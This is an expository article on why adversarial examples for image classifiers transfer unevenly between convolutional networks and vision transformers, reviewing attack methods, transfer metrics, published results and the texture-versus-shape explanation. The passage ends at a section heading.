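# Transfer of adversarial examples between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and why it is asymmetric

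## Adversarial examples, transfer between models, and the architectures compared

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that an image classifier gets it wrong. The attacker computes the change from the inner workings of one classifier, but the image often fools others too, including some with quite different designs. Researchers call this transfer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery of adversarial examples and their transfer to earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that networks with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same altered image.

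For several years, measurements of transfer mostly compared convolutional networks (CNNs) with one another. A CNN slides small shared filters over the image. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed that the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through self-attention, could compete with CNNs. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk knew of no large study of transfer between the two families and carried one out in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021). Transfer between the families is generally weaker than transfer within one, and the rate depends on which family the adversarial examples come from.

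### The perturbation budget

A digital colour image holds three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one of them. If x is the original image and x* the altered one, the rule is

$$\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the left side stands for the largest absolute difference anywhere in the image. Papers write the same budget in several ways. A limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale equals 16/255, or about 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahmood and colleagues give 0.062 for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.031, close to 8/255, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of much smaller images.

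The budget limits how much each number can change, but not how many can change. An attack can therefore change all 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel image at once. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moved every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the score by εmn. For the 224-by-224 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4,700 times the average weight size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel one another, so they typically shift the score by only about a dozen times the size of a typical weight. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

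### Known models and unseen ones

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and trained weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can use one of two methods. The first is to query the classifier many times and adjust the image according to its outputs. The second is transfer, in which the attacker runs a white-box attack on a source model (also called a surrogate), using only that model's gradients, and then submits the resulting image to the target model.

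Researchers who study transfer usually have access to both models but do not use the target's gradients. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, point out that transfer tests can also check whether a model's apparent robustness is real. A model can appear robust because its gradients are uninformative and the white-box attack fails. Adversarial examples from another model do not depend on those gradients, so they can reveal that the model is less robust than it appeared.

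### Four gradient attacks

The attacks in most transfer studies use the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the image. The loss J(x, y) is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image x is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class y, so it rises as that probability falls. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and the rate at which the loss would rise. All four attacks below are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success.

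The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the whole budget, and the attack costs one gradient computation.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, broke this step into many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call I-FGSM, recomputes the gradient after each step of size α:

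$$x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\}, \qquad x^*_0 = x$$

Clipping resets any value that differs from the original by more than ε to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gave 20 when ε was 16.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it, has almost the same update:

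$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)))$$

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π moves the result to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value, this projection is the same clipping as before. The practical difference is that Mądry and colleagues run the attack from many random starting points within the budget to explore more of the loss surface.

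The momentum iterative method (MIM) comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps according to the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total starts at zero, and the factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on a common scale. For example, if the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are 5, 4 and −1 in arbitrary units, I-FGSM moves the value up, up and then down. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 9 and 8, so MIM moves it up all three times. With μ = 0, MIM is the same as I-FGSM.

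According to Dong and colleagues, a plain iterative attack may transfer worse than a single-step or momentum attack because it climbs to a peak in the loss that depends on the source model's particular weights. In their account, a single step is too coarse to reach such a peak, and momentum carries the image past it. They also note that the single-step attack, FGSM, "underfits" the source model and often fails to fool even that. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already suggested overfitting as a possible explanation but did not investigate it further.

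### Counting transfer

Mahmood and colleagues count over m images that both classifiers label correctly before the attack. With Cᵢ as the source model, Cⱼ as the target model and A as the attack, the transfer rate is

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\,C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the target mislabels the k-th adversarial example and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore depends on the source, the target, the attack and the budget.

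Requiring both models to classify the original image correctly keeps ordinary errors out of the transfer rate. Without this requirement, a target with 80% accuracy on ordinary images would show a transfer rate of 20% without any attack. The same images qualify when source and target are swapped, so ordinary errors cannot create a difference between the two directions.

Not every study counts this way. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) report the share of images that a model misclassifies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues keep only the adversarial examples that fooled the source and measure the fraction that also fool the target. If both models correctly classify 1,000 images, and the attack fools the source on 700 of them and the target on 350 of those 700, the rate is 35% on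 Mahmood and colleagues' definition and 50% on Kurakin and colleagues'. The second denominator depends on how well the attack worked on the source, so it can raise the rates in the two directions by different amounts.

### Family gap and directional asymmetry

The family gap is the mean transfer rate within the two architecture families minus the mean rate between them. Measuring the within-family rate requires two separately trained models, because testing an adversarial example on the model that produced it measures a white-box attack. The directional asymmetry is the transfer rate from transformer to CNN minus the rate from CNN to transformer.

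Neither quantity implies the other, as two invented cases make plain. Each case is a 2-by-2 table of transfer rates.

| Source model | Case A, CNN target | Case A, ViT target | Case B, CNN target | Case B, ViT target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 80% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| ViT | 30% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

In case A the family gap is 50 points and the asymmetry is zero. In case B the within-family and between-family rates both average 50%, so the family gap is zero, but the asymmetry is 40 points.

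In case B, the ViT is the better source by 20 points whichever model is the target, and the CNN is the easier target by 20 points whichever model is the source. These two differences add up to the 40-point asymmetry. A large asymmetry can thus arise without any special obstacle between the families, merely because one of them yields stronger adversarial examples or resists them better, so explaining the gap does not necessarily explain the asymmetry.

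### From image to prediction in four architectures

A ResNet is a CNN with shortcut connections that add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50, a common version with 50 layers, can classify a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into one of 1,000 classes. Its first layer slides filters of 7 by 7 pixels over the photograph in steps of two pixels. Later layers, mostly with filters of 3 by 3 or 1 by 1, shrink the resulting grid in stages to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The network averages over the 49 positions, a final layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Each filter applies the same weights everywhere and covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from opposite corners of the photograph only after many layers.

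A ViT begins with patch tokenization: it cuts the image into fixed squares and turns each into one vector, called a token. For an image of height H and width W and patches of P by P pixels, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{H \cdot W}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16^2} = 14 \cdot 14 = 196$$

Each 16 × 16 pixel patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned linear map converts them into a token. Shao and colleagues note that this amounts to a single convolution whose filter size and step both equal the patch size, so neighbouring patches never overlap. The model adds a code for each patch's position and one extra token that collects information for the final decision.

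Self-attention then mixes the tokens. From each token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, with d as the length of a key, they give

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The attention layer compares every query with every key, the softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and each token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Any patch can therefore influence any other as early as the first layer, and the weights depend on the image itself. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. ViT-B/16 repeats this pair of operations 12 times and ViT-L/16 repeats it 24 times (B and L stand for base and large, 16 for the patch size). A final layer then computes the class scores from the extra token.

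MLP-Mixer starts from the same 196 patches but processes them with small fully connected networks, or multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), instead of attention or convolution. Its layers alternate between an MLP that mixes information across the 196 positions, separately for each entry of the token vectors, and one that mixes the entries within each token. Benz and colleagues describe this design as separating per-location from cross-location operations. As in a ViT, distant patches can interact from the first layer, but the trained mixing weights are the same for every image. The model averages the final tokens and computes the class scores from the average.

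A hybrid network combines convolutional and attention layers. In the version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed alongside the ViT, a CNN processes the image first, and the transformer receives the CNN's feature grid instead of raw image patches. Shao and colleagues use a hybrid whose CNN is a ResNet-50, and each position in the feature grid becomes a token. A 14 by 14 grid again yields 196 tokens, but convolutional filters with overlapping receptive fields have already processed the pixels behind each token.

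### BiT and DeiT

A typical ViT differs from a typical ResNet in training data as well as architecture. The ViTs in these comparisons are usually pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on the final task, while the standard ResNets are trained only on the smaller dataset for that task. Big Transfer models (BiT) are ResNet variants that, like the ViTs, are pretrained on a large dataset, either ImageNet-21K or Google's JFT, and then fine-tuned. DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) to compensate for the smaller number of images. Some DeiT models also learn from the outputs of a trained CNN, a procedure called distillation, which further complicates studies of transfer between the two families.

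## What has been measured in each direction

Adversarial examples made on a ViT usually fool a CNN more often than those made on the CNN fool the ViT. For ordinary photographs, the two rates are roughly 40% and 20%, compared with 80% to 90% between two CNNs or two ViTs. The figures depend on the attack, the models and how success is counted. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, researchers have found both this order and the reverse.

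### ImageNet: about 40% against 20%

Mahmood and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between every pair of models, using eight models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and seven for ImageNet. For each pair they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. They attacked the source model with FGSM, PGD and MIM, at budgets of 0.031 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.062 for ImageNet, and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. The rates being compared for the two directions may therefore come from different attacks.

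The settings probably favoured MIM. According to the *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*, PGD took 20 steps, each a twentieth of the budget. A pixel value that starts from its original level can reach the limit only if it moves the same way at every step. MIM's momentum makes this more likely, and Mahmood and colleagues found that MIM examples transferred better than the others.

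Mahmood and colleagues describe the layout of their transfer table inconsistently, placing the source models along the top in the main text and down the side in the caption. The caption is correct. They write that ViT-L-16 misclassified 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 examples made on a BiT model, BiT-50x1, and the table has 5.7% in the BiT-50x1 row and the ViT-L-16 column. Reading the table as the main text describes it would reverse the direction of every asymmetry.

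These are the ImageNet rates for two ViTs and two standard ResNets:

| Source model | ViT-B-16 target | ViT-L-16 target | ResNet-50 target | ResNet-152 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9% | – | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 89.4% | – |

The transfer rate is 44.0% from ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 and 23.8% in the reverse direction. Transfer is also higher from the transformer to the convolutional network in the other three pairs, and the asymmetry averages 19.5 points. The difference between transfer within families and transfer between them is much larger, at 56.6 points (averages of 89.0% and 32.4%).

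Chance in the choice of images cannot explain an asymmetry of this size, since the standard error of a single rate measured on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. In the white-box tests, PGD and MIM fooled every ImageNet model, including the source ResNets, on every image. The more serious limit is that the comparison covers only two ViTs and two ResNets. A third ViT in the same study, with 512-pixel inputs, shows no asymmetry on average against these ResNets.

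### CIFAR-100: the order flips

For the CIFAR datasets, Mahmood and colleagues used three ViTs and two ResNets, with 56 and 164 layers. Each pair of columns in the table below shows both transfer directions for one dataset.

| Pair | CIFAR-10, ViT to ResNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet to ViT | CIFAR-100, ViT to ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 and ResNet-56 | 18.6% | 6.6% | 14.9% | 20.1% |
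| ViT-B-32 and ResNet-164 | 19.9% | 6.8% | 14.0% | 22.1% |
| ViT-B-16 and ResNet-56 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 22.2% |
| ViT-B-16 and ResNet-164 | 14.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| ViT-L-16 and ResNet-56 | 13.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| ViT-L-16 and ResNet-164 | 14.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% |

On CIFAR-10, transfer is higher from ViT to ResNet than from ResNet to ViT for all six pairs, which is the usual order, with averages of 15.7% and 6.8%. On CIFAR-100, the order is reversed for all six pairs, with averages of 10.8% from ViT to ResNet and 20.0% from ResNet to ViT. The asymmetry goes from about +9 points to about −9 points, although the architectures, attacks and budget are the same. Most of the change comes from ResNet-to-ViT transfer, which rises by 13 points, while ViT-to-ResNet transfer falls by 5.

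Mahmood and colleagues discuss the low transfer between families in general but not this change of direction. One possible cause is how the images were selected. The test uses only images that both models classify correctly before the attack. ResNet-56 correctly classifies 92.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but only 71.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 98.9% and 92.8% for ViT-B-16. ResNet-56's errors alone therefore exclude more than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images. The remaining images are easier for ResNet-56 to classify, so the test may overstate how hard it is to fool.

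The white-box results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Those tests also used only images that the model classified correctly, yet after FGSM, ResNet-56 still classified only 6.0% of them correctly on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.0% on CIFAR-10. So the remaining CIFAR-100 images are not inherently hard to attack. The ResNets resist only perturbations made on other models, including other ResNets. Average transfer between the two ResNets also falls, from 85.4% on CIFAR-10 to 71.7% on CIFAR-100.

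The reversal concerns ResNets that Mahmood and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without pretraining. BiT models, which are also CNNs, keep the usual order against the ViTs on the same dataset.

### Fine-tuned models

Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, also tested CIFAR-100 and found the usual order. They used six models pretrained on ImageNet, which were one ViT, two ResNets and three models they class as hybrids. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final classifier for each of three smaller datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (larger images in ten classes). They attacked each model with 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. They tested only images that all six models classified correctly, which left 7,308 for CIFAR-10, 4,542 for CIFAR-100 and 7,517 for STL-10.

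To summarise the results, Li and colleagues give each model one score as a source and another as a target. If T(m, t) is the transfer rate from model m to model t, the source score, which they call transmissibility, is

$$\mathcal{T}_t(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \neq m} T(m,t)^2}$$

The target score, receivability, adds up the squared rates from all other models to m in the same way. On CIFAR-100, the ViT is both the strongest source and the hardest target, with a normalised source score of 0.88 and target score of 0.30. The two ResNets average 0.59 and 0.96. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, individual transfer rates fall as the source becomes more like a CNN and rise as the target does. This pattern is much weaker on STL-10.

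These scores differ from average transfer rates because squaring gives extra weight to high rates. A source that fools one model 90% of the time and another 10% of the time scores 0.91 before normalisation, while one that fools both 50% of the time scores 0.71. Each score also combines transfer within a family with transfer between families. The direction of the result is clear, but its size can't be compared with a difference between two transfer rates.

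Even so, the result shows that CIFAR-100 alone does not cause the reversal. The ResNets had the same ImageNet training as the ViT in Li and colleagues' study, but not in Mahmood and colleagues' study. Other conditions differed too. Li and colleagues chose a budget of 4/255 because many models reached a transfer rate of 100% at 8/255. At a budget close to 8/255, Mahmood and colleagues found rates of 5% to 25% between ViTs and ResNets. Image size probably contributed to this difference. Li and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels on each side, which gave the attacker 49 times as many values to change.

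### One-step attacks and attacks without gradients

Shao and colleagues measured transfer with FGSM alone, at budgets of up to 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale. They chose a one-step attack because earlier work had found that such attacks transfer better than iterative ones. They found that ViTs misclassify few of the adversarial examples made on CNNs, while those made on ViTs cause more errors on other models. They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between models with similar structures. The asymmetry is in the same direction as in the ImageNet results of Mahmood and colleagues, who also used iterative attacks.

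Shao and colleagues report the target model's error rate and do not describe removing images that it already got wrong, so ordinary errors affect some of their comparisons. ViT-L/16 classifies 79.2% of unmodified images correctly and ShuffleNet, a small CNN, 69.4%, so about 10 points of the difference between these two targets could exist without any attack. ViT-B/16 and their larger ResNet-50 variant classify 75.7% and 77.6% correctly, so for that pair ordinary errors would slightly hide the asymmetry.

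Li and colleagues make this criticism of both Shao and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues, but it does not apply to Mahmood and colleagues, who had excluded ordinary errors.

The asymmetry also appears when the attacker uses no gradients. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of their models classified correctly and attacked the models with two query-based methods. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the source model's confidence in the true class. RayS uses only the predicted class and searches for the direction in which the smallest change alters it. They then tested the resulting images on the other models. Images made on ViTs and their variants transferred to CNNs much more often than images made on CNNs transferred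 to ViTs.

This result makes it unlikely that the asymmetry comes only from how gradients pass through the two architectures. RayS is weaker evidence than the Square attack because it searches for the smallest change that works. A model that is harder to fool can therefore end up with larger perturbations, which should transfer better whatever their source. The Square attack avoids this problem because it changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget on any model.

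All of these measurements are from 2021 to 2023 and concern models of that time. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) experimented with ViT and the CNNs ResNet and DenseNet on three datasets of small images. Their main method changes the image in the direction that most alters the model's whole set of class probabilities, instead of following the gradient of the loss. They report better transfer across architectures, but that is not yet evidence about the asymmetry, because an attack that raised the rates in both directions by 10 points would leave the asymmetry unchanged.

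### Allowing for ordinary errors

Benz and colleagues published a full table of rates for I-FGSM with 7 steps and a budget of 16/255. They used ImageNet-like photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They also give each model's accuracy on the same images without an attack, which the first row below shows as an error rate.

| Source model | ViT-B/16 target | ViT-L/16 target | ResNet-18 target | ResNet-50 target |
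|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | – | 84.7% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.8% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 14.7% | – | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 13.6% | 80.6% | – |

The transfer rate is 31.7% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 17.7% in the opposite direction. These figures overstate transfer if they include images that the target misclassified before the attack. Subtracting each target's error rate before the attack leaves 31.7 − 7.0 = 24.7 points from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 17.7 − 9.3 = 8.4 points in the opposite direction. This increases the difference between the two directions from 14.0 to 16.3 points and their ratio from 1.8 to 2.9.

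Whether to subtract ordinary errors depends on what Benz and colleagues counted as a successful attack. For their white-box attacks, they count any prediction that differs from the true class, which would include those errors. They do not repeat this definition for the transfer table, so applying it there is an assumption.

The numbers give some support to the idea that the table includes ordinary errors. ResNet-18's transfer rate as a target is higher than ResNet-50's by 9.2 points when the source is ViT-B/16 and by 9.9 points when the source is ViT-L/16. Its ordinary error rate is 9.3 points higher. After subtracting each target's ordinary error rate, all four rates from ViTs to ResNets lie between 23.9 and 24.7 points, as one would expect if the table included ordinary errors and the two ResNets were equally easy to fool. This could still be a coincidence, and the two ViTs do not follow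 the pattern. ViT-L/16 makes slightly more ordinary errors than ViT-B/16 but has lower transfer rates from both ResNets.

The subtraction also assumes that an image the target got wrong before the attack stays wrong afterwards. If r is the reported rate, e the ordinary error rate, q the share of those errors that remain after the attack, and t the transfer rate among images that the target originally got right, then

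$$r = e\,q + (1-e)\,t, \qquad t = \frac{r - e\,q}{1-e}$$

With q = 1, t is 26.6% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 9.3% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. If the attack happened to correct a tenth of the original errors (q = 0.9), the figures would be 27.3% and 10.3%, so the result depends little on this second assumption. These are not quite the transfer rates that Mahmood and colleagues define, because they include some images that the source model got wrong.

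For other pairs, the correction has the opposite effect. It reduces the asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-18 from 22.7 points to 15.7, because ResNet-18 makes many ordinary errors. All four ViT-ResNet pairs keep the usual order with or without the correction, and their corrected asymmetry ranges from 16 to 21 points.

A stricter test would compare the transfer rates with error rates on images containing random noise of the same size as the perturbation, rather than on clean images. At 16/255, such noise could cause some errors by itself, and those errors would not be evidence that one model's perturbation exploits another model's weaknesses. The rates from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 exceed the ordinary error rates by only 8.4 and 2.9 points, and the clean accuracies alone are not enough to determine how much of that excess comes from adversarial structure and how much from noise.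 The same caution applies to Mahmood and colleagues' lower rates, since choosing correctly classified images removes ordinary errors but not errors that any noise of that size would cause.

### Strong sources or easy targets

In Benz and colleagues' table, the low transfer rates appear when the source and target come from different families. Adversarial examples made on one ResNet fool the other about 81% of the time, and those made on one ViT fool the other 85% to 91% of the time. A low rate from ResNet to ViT therefore doesn't mean that ResNets are weak sources or ViTs are hard targets in general.

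Averages can still show whether one family has an overall advantage. Let V stand for ViT and C for CNN, with the source written first, so that r_VC is the average rate from ViT to CNN. The ViTs' advantage as sources, S, is their average rate across the two target families minus the CNNs' average:

$$S = \frac{r_{VV} + r_{VC}}{2} - \frac{r_{CV} + r_{CC}}{2}$$

In the same way, T measures how much easier CNNs are to fool, averaged over the two source families:

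$$T = \frac{r_{VC} + r_{CC}}{2} - \frac{r_{VV} + r_{CV}}{2}$$

S and T add up to r_VC − r_CV because the within-family rates cancel, so they split the asymmetry exactly into a source part and a target part. The next table applies this split to the ViTs and ResNets in the tables above, leaving out tests of a model against itself or a copy of itself. The rates are averages, S and T are in percentage points, and the figures from Benz and colleagues are uncorrected.

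| Measurement | ViT to ViT | ResNet to ResNet | ViT to ResNet | ResNet to ViT | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet | 90.0% | 88.1% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Benz and colleagues | 87.8% | 81.1% | 36.1% | 16.1% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 85.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% | −1.6 | 10.5 |
| Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 71.7% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 0.6 | −9.8 |

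For the larger photographs, both source and target contribute to the asymmetry. ViTs are better sources by 11 to 13 points (S), and ResNets are easier targets by 7 to 9 points (T). Subtracting the ordinary errors from Benz and colleagues' rates leaves S at 13.4 and lowers T to 5.0. In Li and colleagues' separate source and target scores, the ViT is also the better source and the harder target.

On the CIFAR datasets, nearly all of the asymmetry comes from how easily each family is fooled as a target. ResNets are easier to fool than ViTs on CIFAR-10 and harder to fool on CIFAR-100, while the two families are about equally good as sources on both. Explaining the reversal therefore seems to require explaining why ResNets are more resistant to perturbations from other models on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and ViTs less resistant.

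This split describes the tables but does not identify causes. If the ViTs in a study are unusually similar, for instance because they share pretraining data, the rate from ViT to ViT will be high, and ViTs will seem to be stronger sources and easier targets than they otherwise would. An excess of 10 points in that rate would add 5 points to S and subtract 5 from T, which is enough to change which part is larger on ImageNet. It would matter less for the change between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because an excess of the same size on both datasets cancels out.

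The family gap between ViTs and ResNets varies much less than the asymmetry. It is 57 points for Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet models, 58 for Benz and colleagues' models, 68 for CIFAR-10 and 62 for CIFAR-100. The family gap is about as large where the asymmetry reverses as where it runs in the usual direction.

### High or low transfer from vision transformers

Researchers describe transfer from ViTs in opposite ways, sometimes in the same paper. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made on transformers transfer best. Mahmood and colleagues call transfer between ViTs and BiT models "extremely low", although in their examples it is three to seven times as high from ViT to BiT as from BiT to ViT. Shao and colleagues report that adversarial examples from ViTs transfer well to CNNs. But in their review of related work, they say that Naseer and colleagues investigated the "weak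 transferability" of adversarial examples from ViTs, and they credit their own paper with finding this weak transferability.

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare. In Benz and colleagues' table, the figure for transfer from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 is 31.7%. Comparing it with the 17.7% in the reverse direction shows the asymmetry, while comparing it with the 81.6% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 shows the gap between architecture families.

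The better source model for an attacker depends on what they know about the target. If they know it is a ResNet, they should use a ResNet, because the ViT would fool it less than half as often. If the target is equally likely to be a ViT or a ResNet, the ViT is the better choice. Based on Benz and colleagues' table, ViT-B/16 would then succeed about 60% of the time on average and ResNet-50 about 48%.

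Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these results. CNNs and ViTs may rely on different image features, so a perturbation that disrupts the features one model uses leaves the other's largely intact. ViTs also split the image into patches and relate them through self-attention, which may weaken perturbations made on a CNN. The difference may instead come from training data, image size and other conditions that vary with the architecture. Finally, standard gradient attacks may suit ViTs poorly, in which case the measured rates understate how well adversarial examples from ViTs can transfer.

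## The view that the two families rely on different image features

A CNN might identify a cat mainly by its fur and a ViT mainly by its outline. Disrupting the fur would then fool the CNN but not the ViT. Benz and colleagues interpret their transfer results this way, suggesting that adversarial examples transfer well within a family because its members learn similar features.

The fuller argument concerns spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness or colour changes across an image. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur, small print and sharp edges contain high ones. According to this argument, CNNs rely on texture and fine detail, so an attack on a CNN puts most of its perturbation into high frequencies. ViTs respond less to changes at those frequencies, so the perturbation mostly fails against them. An attack on a ViT has to alter coarser features, which CNNs also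 use, so its perturbation works on both families to some extent. If every step holds, the argument explains both the family gap and the usual direction of the asymmetry.

### Texture and shape in conflict

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether CNNs depend more on texture or on shape by making images in which the two indicate different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, clock and elephant. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs in the experiment classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

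If a model names the shape's class n_s times and the texture's class n_t times, its shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither class do not count toward the shape bias, which was 95.9% for human observers and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The three older CNNs scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

Local patterns alone are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 variant limited to patterns within 9-by-9-pixel patches. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. But convolution does not force a network to rely on texture. When they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

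These experiments predate the ViT. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) review later work in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and report that ViTs have less texture bias than CNNs, which they attribute to the ViTs' global attention.

### Doubts about texture bias in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies question what the cue-conflict test measures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that CNNs choosing from all ImageNet classes named the shape's class for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's class for 21%, on average. When they could choose only from the classes in the test, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias, calculated by dividing the shape figure by the sum of the two, was therefore 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same models and images. People also had trouble with the images. Their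 answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Shape bias also depends on where the texture appears. In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it from the background, without changing the shapes, raised the models' shape bias by as much as training on images with altered textures did.

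Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, which avoided conflicting cues. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after texture suppression, 83% after global shape suppression and only 28% after local shape suppression. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods or architectures, including ViTs, can reduce this reliance.

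Their shuffling was a stronger manipulation than their smoothing, though. By their own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves 18% of an image's shape, while the smoothing filter leaves 52% of its texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The difference between 80% and 28% therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture.

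Texture and high frequency are different things. Local shapes, such as the contours of an eye or a wheel, also contain high frequencies, so a CNN that relies on them could be just as vulnerable to fine-grained perturbations as one that relies on fur. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on altered textures coped better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with almost every image distortion they tried, but worse with blurring, which removes high frequencies. It relied more on shape and, apparently, on fine detail as well. The argument about transfer therefore doesn't need texture bias, provided that CNNs and their perturbations depend more on high frequencies than ViTs and their perturbations do.

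### Attacks limited to one frequency band

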